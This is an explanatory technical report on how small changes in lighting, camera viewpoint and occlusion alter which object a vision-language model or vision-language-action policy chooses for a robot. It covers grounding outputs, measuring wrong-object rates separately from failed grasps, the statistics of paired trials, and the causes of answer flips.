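# How small changes in lighting, viewpoint and occlusion affect which object a vision-language model picks out for a robot

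## How does a robot use a vision-language model to choose an object?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence model that takes images and text as input and returns text, sometimes with coordinates that mark a place in the image. Robots use VLMs to find the objects people ask for. When someone tells a kitchen robot to pick up the red mug, for example, the model receives a camera image of the counter and has to locate that mug among the plates and other mugs. Researchers call this grounding. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) defines grounding broadly as the ability to locate objects, regions or concepts in an image from a description or an instruction.

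Everything the arm does afterwards depends on that match, and the match can change even when the scene looks almost the same to a person. If someone turns on a lamp, bumps the camera or puts a cereal box in front of half the mug, the robot may reach for a different object even though the instruction still names the same one.

The robot's design determines where such a mistake occurs. In a modular system, one component marks the target object and another plans the grasp. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions, without first marking the target.

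### From words to a marked object

In a modular system, the VLM first divides the picture into a grid of square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. It converts each patch into a list of numbers and processes these together with the words of the instruction. The output can be a box, defined by four numbers, a point, defined by two, or a mask, which labels every pixel as part of the chosen object or not.

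Many VLMs write the coordinates out as digits. In *ACE-Brain-0.6*, Wang, Tao, He and colleagues (2026) further trained a general VLM to build an open model for robot scenes, also called ACE-Brain-0.6. The model gives each coordinate as a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and returns "none" if the object is absent. In an image 640 pixels wide, one step on that scale is about two thirds of a pixel, so the notation itself loses almost no precision.

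Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint Better Pointing for VLMs with Grounding Tokens*, built a model that points by selecting parts of the image instead of writing coordinates. The model scores every region of 28 by 28 pixels against the phrase and picks the highest-scoring one, however narrow its lead. It then picks a 14-by-14-pixel patch inside that region, and finally one of nine cells inside the patch, which gives a precision of about 4.7 pixels. The first step largely settles which object the robot will go for, since the later steps only refine the spot within the chosen region.

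A VLM that has not been trained to output coordinates can still choose an object for a robot. In the set-of-marks method, which Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit also describe, a separate program divides the image into regions and prints a number or letter on each. The VLM answers with the label of the region it chooses, and the other program supplies that region's position. The VLM has to read the labels correctly to pick the right region.

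Masks often come from two models run in sequence. In *From Grounding to Manipulation*, Sui, Tian and colleagues (2025) cite a sample-collecting robot in which Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text, draws a box around the object and a second model, SAM, traces the object's outline inside the box. A conventional controller then controls the grasp. In *HiFi-CS*, Bhat, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) instead used a single network to turn a phrase into a mask, and reported that it found the right object in 90.33 per cent of cases across 15 real tabletop scenes.

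Researchers usually score a box or mask by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1, and two regions that do not overlap score 0. Predictions that score above a chosen threshold, commonly 0.5, count as correct. The share counted as correct can depend heavily on that threshold. On photographs of object types absent from its training data, the model of Bhat and colleagues scored above 0.5 in 79.7 per cent of cases but above 0.9 in only 25.4 per cent.

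### From a pixel to a place on the counter

A marked pixel is not yet somewhere a hand can go. The robot also needs the distance, which a depth camera measures for each pixel. The standard pinhole model of a camera then gives the sideways position:

X = (u − c)Z / f

Here u is the pixel's column, c is the column at the optical centre of the image, Z is the depth, f is the focal length in pixels, and X is the distance to the left or right of the camera's axis. The same formula with rows in place of columns gives the vertical position. The robot then converts the result into coordinates the arm can use, based on a calibration of where the camera sits relative to the arm.

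If a camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and a mug is 0.8 metres away, a VLM point that is 20 pixels too far to the right moves the grasp point by 20 × 0.8 / 600 = 0.027 metres, or about 2.7 centimetres. The model of Clark and colleagues first selects a 28-pixel region, which by the same formula covers about 3.7 centimetres of counter. Its final cell covers about 6 millimetres.

A mug 8 centimetres wide spans 60 pixels in this picture. If the predicted box is the right size but 20 pixels too far to one side, it and the correct box share 40 of the 80 columns they cover together, which gives an IoU of exactly 0.5. This prediction passes the usual test but can still send the hand 2.7 centimetres off, a third of the mug's width.

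A small error in where the model points can become a large error in depth. If the point slips just past the rim of a mug and lands on a wall 30 centimetres behind it, the mark moves only a few pixels but the computed position jumps back 30 centimetres. A mask gives some protection because the grasp planner receives many points instead of one. In the system of Bhat and colleagues, the mask and the depth map are combined into a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the object's visible surface, and a separate model uses it to work out where to put the gripper and at what angle. Some planners only allow the gripper to approach from above, while others allow any direction, which helps when neighbouring objects are in the way.

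General-purpose models can now do much of this geometry themselves. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, control a robot that had to place a loaded fruit basket on a black sponge. Astra marked points along the basket's rim and at the sponge's corners, used depth readings to estimate the centre of each object, and subtracted one centre from the other to calculate the movement. An error in either centre would have carried over directly into the movement, although Astra rechecked the basket's pose while lowering it.

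### The right mug in the wrong place, or the wrong mug

All the errors worked out so far are errors of position, in which the robot goes for the red mug but aims badly. In a clear example from Wang and colleagues, Astra was asked which part of a mug to grip to lift it, and it put its point close to the handle but just outside the outline that counted as correct.

Choosing the wrong object is a different kind of error. Sui and colleagues found that Grounding DINO persistently mistook a screwdriver for a marker pen. The model can draw a box that fits the wrong object perfectly, and the robot can then grasp that object flawlessly, so better depth sensing or a steadier gripper would not help. In the example above, a blue mug standing 15 centimetres to the right of the red one is about 112 pixels away, so a model that confuses the two misses its target by that full distance.

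In clutter the distinction gets blurry. If the two mugs touch, a point that strays a little over 30 pixels from the centre of the red one is already on the blue one, and the position of the point alone does not reveal whether the model aimed badly or meant the other mug. (Many published scores count both simply as misses, so separating them takes other measures.)

The model may also find nothing. Wang and colleagues report that Astra often located objects that were absent, while ACE-Brain-0.6 more often missed objects that were present. If a mug is half hidden, the first error would tend to send the arm to something else, and the second would tend to leave it idle.

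Identity errors can occur even without a perturbation, which is a change to the scene or image that leaves the correct object the same. Sui and colleagues kept lighting and camera angle nearly constant and measured how accurately models recognised household objects on a cluttered table. The better of two Grounding DINO versions averaged 41 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model they tried, averaged 82 per cent. In the most cluttered scenes, they scored 35 and 79 per cent.

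Newer models do better. On 2,591 questions about frames from robot recordings, Wang and colleagues measured scores of 93.4 per cent for their own ACE-Brain-0.6, 91.1 for GPT-6 Astra, 90.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78.5 for Gemini 4 Argon. These scores are only a rough guide to how often a robot would pick the right object, because they average over 14 types of question, including counting and spotting absent objects, and because the team built both the test and the top-scoring model. But they suggest that the best VLMs of late 2026 still make mistakes in ordinary scenes, even when the lighting hasn't been changed.

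### When the choice shows only in the motion

Given the same instruction, "pick up the red mug", a VLA takes in the camera images and outputs numbers that move the arm and open or close the gripper, without producing a box to inspect. Some VLAs generate these numbers one after another, much as a language model generates words. Others start from random noise and refine it into a whole stretch of movement. The model then repeats the process with new images.

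*Point-It-Out* (2025) makes finding the named object the first of its benchmark's three stages, arguing that any robot policy that follows language has to locate the object, implicitly or explicitly, before acting on it. A VLA usually does this implicitly, so an observer has to infer the chosen object from the path of the hand. Early in the reach, a path towards the red mug may look like a path towards the blue one beside it. Even when the hand arrives at the red mug, the policy may have repeated a movement learned in training and relied little on the instruction.

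Looking inside the network does not easily show which object the model has chosen. NEO-VLA, which a team from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime Research and Ropedia released in November 2026, processes pixels and words together in every layer of one network, and a second module reads from those layers to produce continuous motion. According to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), the team found that geometry, appearance and the instruction each affected the predicted action most strongly at a different depth. If that holds for other vision-language-action models, there may be no single layer that shows the chosen object.

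Sui and colleagues argue for modular systems partly because a person can inspect the detections. The drawback is that a mistake in perception passes to the later stages with nothing to correct it.

Many current robots combine the two designs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a VLM that outputs only text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). It plans the steps of a task and hands the movement to a VLA (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Gemini Robotics 2, the VLA released alongside it in July, can control entire humanoids, according to Parada (*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). Its successor followed in November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). SenseTime's SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B, released on 25 November, is a VLM that can either call a VLA or write code to drive the arm, according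 to DoNews (*商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版*, 2026).

In a combined system, the VLM can pass its choice to the VLA as a point in the image or as words. A point records the choice before the arm moves. If the VLM sends only the words "pick up the red mug", the VLA has to find the mug again, and a change in the image can cause a mistake at that step too.

### What counts as a small change

Lighting changes alter the amount, colour or direction of the light on the scene. For example, a passing cloud dims the scene, a warm bulb makes a white mug look cream, and a window puts a bright streak across the mug's glaze. The viewpoint changes when the camera moves relative to the scene. An external camera, fixed with a view of the whole workspace, shifts when someone bumps its stand, while a wrist camera sits on the robot's hand and moves with every reach. Occlusion means that something blocks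 part of the view, such as the robot's own arm or a box in front of the mug.

A change counts as a perturbation only if the right answer stays the same. If the camera moves to the other side of the counter, "the red mug" still refers to the same mug, but "the mug on the left" may refer to a different one. Under a deep red lamp, a white mug and a red mug can look so alike that the image no longer shows which is which. A robot that changes its choice in these cases has not necessarily made a mistake.

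"Small" is harder to define, because it can refer to pixels, to what a person sees or to physical units, and a change that is small by one measure is often large by another. Turning the example camera by two degrees is a small physical movement, and a person comparing the two pictures might not notice it. But it shifts the picture sideways by about 21 pixels and changes the pixel values along every edge and texture. If nobody recalibrates the camera, the computed grasp point also moves by about 2.8 centimetres, even when the VLM marks the mug perfectly in both pictures.

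A person adapts within moments when a room is dimmed by a fifth, but a camera with fixed exposure records a darker value at nearly every pixel. Anyone in the room can see a bright sticker three centimetres across, but at 0.8 metres from the camera it covers only about 500 pixels, less than 0.2 per cent of a 640-by-480 image. An image can also be altered by adding or subtracting one or two brightness levels at each pixel, in a pattern that people would not notice and that a lamp could not produce. A result for one of these kinds of small change is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a figure for "small changes" is meaningful only if its unit is given.

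How often a change causes the wrong choice also depends on whether the change is accidental or deliberate. Passing clouds and bumped tripods occur regardless of how the model responds, and a researcher who samples such changes learns how often they cause errors. Someone who wants the robot to fail will use the model's responses to search for a change that causes an error. Suppose that one lamp position in 200 makes the robot take the blue mug by mistake. Placing the lamp at random causes the mistake 0.5% of the time, but a search through all 200 positions finds it every time.

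## How can a wrong choice be told apart from a failed grasp?

Experimenters have to record which object a robot reaches for to measure how often a change in lighting or camera position makes it choose the wrong one. Most published robot experiments give only the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. A trial scores zero whether the robot lifts the wrong mug or drops the right one. Relative robustness scores, which divide the success rate under a change by the success rate without it, don't separate these two failures either.

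Two tests in *VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) show that a robot can have similar success rates in two settings but fail for different reasons. The team took π0.5, a VLA already trained on data from many kinds of robot, and trained it further on 28 demonstrations of putting cables in a bag. When they moved the cable around the table, the robot succeeded in 17 of 48 trials (35.4 per cent), and all 31 failures were missed grasps. When they put a cable, a banana and a spoon on the table together and named one of them, it succeeded in 8 of 24 trials (33.3 per cent), and in 11 of the 16 failures it grasped an object the instruction had not named.

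### Measuring the choice separately

The most direct measure is the wrong-object rate, the share of trials in which the robot approaches or grasps a distractor, meaning an object it might take instead of the target. In the three-object test this was 11 in 24, or 45.8 per cent. A choice is easy to score when the gripper closes on an object and harder when it moves back and forth between two. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, scores the robot's first recognisable choice. A robot that chooses the right object and then drops it still gets credit for the choice, and an initial wrong choice still counts as wrong if the robot later corrects it.

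Another approach is to measure success at each stage. The chance of finishing a task is the chance of going for the right object, multiplied by the chance of finishing once the robot has done so:

P(success) = P(right object) × P(finish | right object)

The vertical bar means "given". In the three-object test, the robot went for the named object 13 times in 24 and bagged it 8 times, so 0.542 × 0.615 = 0.333. Bucker and colleagues then steered the VLA's movements towards the named object without retraining the model. With steering, the robot went for the right object 23 times in 24 and bagged it 15 times, so 0.958 × 0.652 = 0.625. Success nearly doubled, although the robot barely improved at bagging the right object once it had gone for it.

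The same calculation applies to a much larger gap in *Labference*, where the robot has to add one of four weights to a scale to reach a target mass. A version of π0.5 trained for the task took the right weight in 10 of 50 trials and completed 8 of them. A system controlled by a GPT model took the right weight in all 10 of its trials and completed 8 of them, because poor grips sometimes let the weight slip or fall. Once they had the right weight, both finished the job 8 times out of 10, so the gap came from the choice of weight. Choosing correctly required arithmetic as well as sight, and π0.5 did no better than a random pick, which would be right a quarter of the time.

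### Where one policy loses the object

Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, measured success stage by stage while adding look-alike objects to the scene. They used Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a network that learns from demonstrations to turn camera images and joint positions into short sequences of arm movements. ACT has no language input, and its training fixes which object it should take, so its mistakes are not failures to match a phrase to an object. The same stage-by-stage measurement can be applied to VLMs and VLAs, but ACT's error rates may not carry over to them.

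The team set up two simulated tasks. In Task 1, the arm moves a randomly placed object to a container in a fixed position. In Task 2, the container's position varies too. ACT learned each task from 100 scripted demonstrations without distractors. For the tests, the team added objects and containers that matched the correct ones in colour, in shape or in neither, with one to three distractors of each kind. They ran 600 trials per condition, using three separately trained copies of the policy, each run with four random seeds and 50 trials per seed.

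Without distractors, ACT succeeded in 98.5 per cent of trials on Task 1 and 99.7 per cent on Task 2. With three distractors of the target's colour on Task 2, it picked up the target in only 39.2 per cent of trials. Once it had picked the target, it lifted it 93.8 per cent of the time, and it placed 95.5 per cent of the objects it had lifted. Multiplying the three gives the overall success rate:

0.392 × 0.938 × 0.955 = 0.351

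Out of every 100 trials, about 61 failed because the policy chose the wrong object, 2 failed at the lift and 2 at the placement. The policy could still carry out the movement, and nearly all the failures came from its choice of object.

The pick rate alone does not establish that conclusion, because it also falls when the arm aims between two look-alikes and grasps nothing. The same policy almost never failed when the distractors were absent, and Chavan and colleagues infer from this that the problem is one of choice. A separate test with cups gives more direct evidence. In that test, the policy received a small picture of its target with no information about position. When the researchers swapped in a picture of a distractor, the share of trials in which the robot took that distractor rose from 0–1 per cent to 35–91 per cent.

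A robot can also choose wrongly when it places the object. With two extra containers of the same shape as the right one, ACT still picked the correct object in 97.5 per cent of trials, but its placement rate after a successful pick and lift fell to 33.9 per cent. Colour caused the most confusion between objects, and shape the most between containers, though the team warns that this may hold only for the items they used.

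### What the three interventions gained

Chavan and colleagues tried three remedies. They pasted artificial distractors into the training images to stop the policy relying on accidental cues. They added a training penalty that steered part of the network's attention towards the object during picking and the container during placing. They also gave the policy cropped pictures of the right object and container, with a small predictor to decide which it needed at each moment. The table shows success with one distractor of each kind in the scene.

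| Policy | Task 1, simulated | Task 2, simulated | Task 1, real arm | Task 2, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT | 39.5% | 14.0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pasted distractors only | 100.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| All three remedies | 94.5% | 88.5% | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The policy trained only on pasted distractors solved Task 1 but had trouble placing the object in Task 2. After a successful pick and lift, it placed the object correctly 66.3 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for the policy with all three remedies. The team compared the networks' internal activity and found that the policy trained only on pasted distractors responded least to look-alikes but had a weaker representation of the container's position. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a policy has to keep track of where the right object is as well as ignore distractors.

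The comparison slightly favors the policy with all three remedies, because it is shown what its target looks like. On the real arm, making that picture began with a person marking the object by hand. The remedies did no visible harm in scenes without distractors. The standard and modified policies both succeeded 17 times in 20 on Task 1, and 16 and 15 times respectively on Task 2.

In a small part of the work, the team trained π0.5, a VLA, to handle a medical instrument, with a coloured cue in the image to guide it. The robot succeeded in 20 of 25 trials without the cue and in all 25 with it. All five failures came at steps where the robot had to choose between two destinations. The evidence is preliminary because each step had five trials per condition and the instructions differed between some of the conditions.

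### Judging the cause from video

A simulator can check each stage automatically. With a real robot, someone usually has to watch the video and decide what went wrong.

Movement errors are the most common failure in several of these studies. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, labelled 180 failures of four policies, some on a real robot and some in simulation. Misaligned grasps made up 32 per cent and failures to follow the instruction 10 per cent. Two of the policies usually brought the gripper to roughly the right place but then missed the object (a sponge, for example, by less than a centimetre). In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), experts who reviewed videos of household tasks also found that failed grasps were the most common error, and they counted confusion between objects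 separately. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a typical case in which the system picked out the correct object, which then slipped from an unstable grip.

Elsewhere the choice is the main problem. *APT* (2026) sorts 20 trials of a VLA into 13 successes, 6 failures to follow the instruction and 1 failure of physical execution. *FIT-MAC* (2026) shows both kinds of failure in one system. In one example, the VLM chose the wrong bowl and the arm grasped it. In another, the VLM chose the right bowl but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it.

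Much of this variation may come from the objects on the table. *ProgVLA* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 32 failures in 100 real trials, and in 4 of them the robot grasped the wrong object. All 4 happened on a white table with five soft sea-animal toys, where the team ran only 20 trials, so the wrong-object rate there was 20 per cent, against 4 per cent overall. The success rate does not show this difference, since it was 70 per cent on the white table and 67.5 per cent in the toy kitchen where the other trials took place.

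The label also depends on the labelling rule. Zhang and colleagues label the earliest error that led to the failure, whereas Bucker and colleagues label the first event that ended the trial. Suppose a robot reaches for the blue mug, swerves late to the red one, grips it at a bad angle and drops it. This is a wrong choice under the first rule and a drop under the second. When objects touch, the label is ambiguous under any rule. In *Anchoring Attention in Clutter* (2026), 36.1 per cent of failed grasps happened because the hand reached for the seam between two touching objects.

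Researchers can test the choice without relying on a viewer's judgement by keeping the movement the same and making the choice easier. In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) gave three VLAs instructions such as to put whichever soda can was closest to a toy aeroplane in a bowl. They then repeated the same 120 scenes with instructions that named the object directly. Success rose from 60.8 to 89.2 per cent for one VLA, from 45.0 to 83.3 for another and from 41.7 to 81.7 for the third. The robots could evidently make most of the movements, so much of the original failure came from not working out what the instruction meant. The test does not fully separate wrong choices from failed movements because, as the team notes, new wording can also change the path of the arm.

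A similar check would work for lighting. If the robot takes the blue mug instead of the red one under a new lamp, researchers can remove the blue mug and try again under the same lamp. If the robot then grasps the red mug without trouble, the lamp has not impaired its ability to grasp that mug.

### What 20 trials can settle

Counts this small leave a lot of room for luck. A 95 per cent Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed count. For a share p of n trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives its two ends as:

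[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The 13 successes in 20 on Chavan and colleagues' real arm give an interval of roughly 43 to 82 per cent, and the 12 in 20 on Task 2 give 39 to 78 per cent. These overlap so much that the trials do not show which task was harder. For the standard policy, 0 in 20 gives an interval of 0 to 16 per cent. That is well below 43 per cent, so 20 trials are enough to show that the modified policy copes better with distractors, though not how much better.

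Practical constraints often limit tests on real robots to between 10 and 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that with 10 trials and a success rate near one half, the interval around the measured rate extends about 30 percentage points either way, and that narrowing this to 10 points takes about 100 trials. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that telling a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 takes about 356 independent trials per policy. If a lamp lowers a robot's success rate by 10 points, the drop could easily go unnoticed in a typical hardware test. Wrong-object rates are just as uncertain. The 4 wrong toys in 20 trials on Kim and colleagues' white table are consistent with any rate from about 8 to 42 per cent.

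### Why the same scene has to run twice

Suppose a robot wrongly takes the blue mug in 6 of 20 trials under a new lamp. It might have made the same mistakes under the old lamp too, just as Sui and colleagues' detector confused objects under nearly constant light. Comparing these trials with 20 others under the old lamp helps only if the two sets of scenes were equally hard.

In a paired trial, researchers run the same scene with and without the change, keeping the objects, instruction and robot's starting position the same. If the robot takes the red mug under the old lamp and the blue mug under the new one, the change of lamp is a plausible cause of the different choice.

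Pairs also give the flip rate, the share of cases in which a model's output changes after a perturbation, whether or not the first output was correct. This can be very different from the change in accuracy. If, in 100 pairs, the new lamp turns 10 right choices into wrong ones, turns 8 wrong choices into right ones, and swaps one wrong object for another in 5 more, accuracy falls by only 2 points but the flip rate is 23 per cent. A low flip rate does not guarantee accuracy either, since a model that always picks the blue mug has a flip rate of zero.

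*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports that changes in exposure flipped 19.1 per cent of one vision-language model's answers in a set of 560 cases based on robot scenes, and 26.3 per cent of another's in a set of 567. The models were answering questions, so these rates do not show how often a robot would have reached for a different object.

In robot trials, too, gains in some episodes can offset losses in others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, ran a VLA through 80 simulated kitchen episodes with and without each of several changes. One change to the camera angle left the success rate unchanged even though 8 of the 80 episodes had a different outcome, so four must have gone from success to failure and four from failure to success. Two other changes, turning the external camera by up to 6 degrees and slightly blurring the images, each lowered the success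 rate by 18.8 percentage points. But among the episodes that failed only after the change, the robot missed the first milestone in 19.0 per cent of cases with the turned camera and 36.4 per cent with the blur. The milestones track progress through the task, so missing the first one could mean either a wrong choice or a failed grasp.

To judge whether a difference between paired runs is more than luck, researchers often use McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Say b pairs went from success to failure and c pairs went the other way. If the change had no real effect, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss. When there are fewer than 25 of them, *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven as:

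p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) × (1/2)^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of b + c. If six pairs differ and all go the same way, p = 2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Repeating a scene adds less evidence than testing a new one, because the repeats are not independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) therefore relies mainly on intervals that keep all the repeats of a scene together.

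Even carefully matched runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the lighting. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes two runs of an unmodified policy on the same 16 episodes with the same random seeds. The policy succeeded 14 times in one run and 8 times in the other. All six differences favoured the same run, so McNemar's test gives p = 0.031, which would suggest a real effect even though nothing had been changed. In other reruns with unchanged policies, between 28 and 58 per cent of outcomes differed.

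Paired trials need a control in which nothing changes. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark, requires an episode replayed without changes to reproduce the original run. A real robot never repeats itself exactly, so its control has to measure how often its choice varies under the same conditions. If the robot switches from the red mug to the blue one in 5 of 100 pairs under the old lamp, and in 12 of 100 when the second trial uses a new lamp, the new lamp accounts for roughly 7 of those 12 wrong choices.

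## Why can a barely visible change alter a model's answer?

If a model picks the red mug in one picture and the blue mug in an almost identical one, some step between the pixels and the output has turned a small difference into a large one. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, write the usual design of a VLM as a chain:

v = E(I)

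h = P(v)

next piece of output = M(h, Q, output so far)

The vision encoder E turns the image I into features v, a list of numbers for each patch of the image. The projector P converts v into h, a form the language model can combine with words. The language model M takes h and the question or instruction Q and produces the output one piece at a time. M never receives the original pixels, so the image can affect the output only through h.

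### From pixels to patches

Software usually resizes the camera image before the encoder receives it. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Scaling the earlier 640-pixel-wide picture of the counter to that width shrinks the red mug from 60 pixels across to about 32. Each new pixel is a weighted average of several old ones, and the weights depend on how the two pixel grids line up. Shifting the picture by one pixel therefore changes how the resized mug looks as well as where it appears. Its edge mixes with the counter in different proportions, and a thin detail such as the handle can become fainter or sharper.

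Dividing the picture into patches adds to the effect. With patches 14 pixels wide, the resized mug is about two and a quarter patches across, so it touches either three or four columns of patches, depending on where its left edge falls. A 2-pixel shift replaces a seventh of each patch with content from the patch beside it. A patch that held the whole handle may now hold half of it and some of the counter.

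The encoder also attaches a code to each patch for its position in the image. Fan and colleagues suspect that the position codes and the arbitrary cuts between patches both make VLMs sensitive to where an object is. In their benchmark, V2R-Bench, Qwen2-VL named the direction of an arrow correctly in 39.4 per cent of cases when the arrow was in the middle of the image and 44.1 per cent when it was further out. Size mattered too. The accuracy of a LLaVA model fell as objects got smaller, and levelled off at its lowest when an object filled about a hundredth of the image. A mug 60 pixels wide and equally tall fills 1.2 per cent of a 640-by-480 picture, so an ordinary object on a robot's counter can be close to that limit. (These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the limit may be lower in newer ones.)

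### From features to a choice

To find out where a network loses information, researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers at one stage. If the probe can tell a cat from a dog, those numbers still contain the information needed to distinguish them. Fan and colleagues found a large loss at LLaVA-1.5's projector, where a probe's object recognition accuracy fell from 44.2 per cent on the encoder's features to 3.2 per cent after projection. In Qwen2-VL, whose encoder was trained together with the language model, accuracy instead rose from 44.6 to 65.9 per cent.

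Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, found much smaller losses at the projector. They tested LLaVA-NEXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, on photographs with added noise, blur and snow. The corruption lowered a probe's accuracy from 97.3 to 89.7 per cent at the encoder and from 96.6 to 88.2 per cent after projection. The accuracy of the model's written answers fell from 94.1 to 87.3 per cent. Most of the damage was already present in the encoder's output.

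Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Fan and colleagues used 90 kinds of object in varied positions and sizes, while Chandhok and colleagues used a standard set of photographs with fewer kinds of object. Both teams tested older models, so neither result settles which step matters most in current models.

A vision-language model can also confuse similar objects that its image encoder distinguishes. When LLaVA-NEXT had to name dog breeds, a probe on the encoder's features was right 90.4 per cent of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 31.0 per cent. The language model made poor use of the information in those features. The same could happen with two mugs that differ only in the shape of the handle.

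At the last step, the model compares scores. Suppose that the red mug scores 2.1 and the blue mug 1.9 (both numbers are invented). If a small shift lowers the red mug's score by 0.3, to 1.8, the blue mug wins. If the red mug had started at 3.9, with a gap of 2, the same loss would leave it well ahead. With r and b as the two scores before the shift and r′ and b′ as the scores after it, the order swaps when:

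(r − r′) − (b − b′) > r − b

The model switches from the red mug to the blue one only if the red mug's score falls more than the blue mug's, and the difference between the two drops is larger than the red mug's original lead. A change that lowers both scores equally does not affect the choice, however large it is.

Models that write coordinates compare scores one digit at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, a red mug might be centred at 450 and a blue mug, 112 pixels to its right, at 625. If the scores for the first digits, 4 and 6, are nearly tied, a tiny change, such as shifting the picture by a pixel or two, can make the model write a 6. Each digit depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the number will probably fit the blue mug, and the point will move by 112 pixels.

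### Near-ties explain only part of it

If every flip came from a near-tie, the model's probabilities would barely move when its answer changed. Under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, the red mug has a probability of 55 per cent when it scores 2.1 and its rival scores 1.9. If the mug's score drops by 0.3 to 1.8, its probability falls to 47.5 per cent and the model picks the rival. With the wider gap of 2, the same drop lowers the mug's probability from 88 to 85 per cent, and the model still picks it.

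Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, describe a case that looks quite different from the mug example. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, whether a photograph contained two monarch butterflies. The model answered yes, but when they moved the picture two pixels to the left, it answered no. Other small shifts also changed the answer. The probability made large jumps instead of staying near one half. To go from 90 per cent to 10, for instance, the gap between two scores has to change by 4.4, about 15 times as much as in the mug example. A jump of that size suggests that the shift altered something earlier in the chain, perhaps the features that separate one butterfly from the other.

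That is a single photograph, and near-ties play a larger role in the team's results over many images. There, the stability of an answer under visual changes had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's confidence in it, and answers with a wide gap mostly survived. Both explanations probably hold. A narrow gap makes a flip easy, and on some images a small shift moves the scores so far that even a wide gap does not prevent one. Stable answers were also right more often, so instability could serve as a warning sign of error.

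### The same images flip repeatedly

Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered versions of each image in NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions about photographs. Some of the changes are easy to see, such as rotating the picture by 30 degrees or printing a phrase like "Answer Yes" across it in red. Others shift the picture sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, and the columns pushed off one edge reappear at the other.

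The table gives flip rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column is the share of images whose answer would flip at least once if each version had the same independent chance of changing it.

| Change to the image | Versions per image | Altered images with a changed answer | Images that flipped at least once | Expected if flips were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 8 | 6% | 17% | 39% |
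| Padding or cropping | 8 | 7% | 17% | 44% |
| Shrinking to 90% | 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Shrinking with padding | 2 | 8% | 9% | 15% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 2 | 8% | 17% | 15% |
| Printed text | 6 | 9% | 25% | 43% |
| All changes | 27 | 7% | 36% | 86% |

If each of the 27 versions had an independent 7 per cent chance of flipping the answer, 86 per cent of images would flip at least once (1 − 0.93^27 = 0.86). Only 36 per cent did, so the flips cluster on certain images. Those images flipped under about five of their 27 versions on average. Rotation is the exception, since left and right turns mostly changed the answers on different images.

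If the same is true of robot scenes, an average flip rate of 7 per cent is a poor guide to any one scene. The model's choice might stay the same however the camera is nudged at one counter, but change with every third nudge at another.

The team also tested two commercial models on 560 of the images. Sideways shifts changed GPT-4o's answer at least once on 19 per cent of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash's on 17 per cent, about the same as for the much smaller Qwen model. Printed text changed GPT-4o's answer on 92 per cent of images. Both commercial models are several generations old, and their rates can't be used to predict those of GPT-6 Astra or other leading models of late 2026. Two studies from 2026 cover newer open models.

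### Why a mild blur can do more harm than near-darkness

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on 869 multiple-choice questions about images, then repeated the questions under 133 distortion settings. The strongest darkening, which cut every pixel to a tenth of its brightness, lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The mildest glass blur, which slightly scrambles nearby pixels, as frosted glass does, lowered it by 8.1 points.

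The average drop of 1.6 points under darkening may be too low. It is hard to reconcile with the 4.0-point drop the paper reports for the three Qwen3-VL models under the same darkening. Glass blur still did more harm, lowering those models' scores by 7.0 points. It also turned more answers from right to wrong, 7.9 to 14.2 per cent depending on the model, compared with 2.5 to 6.6 per cent for darkening.

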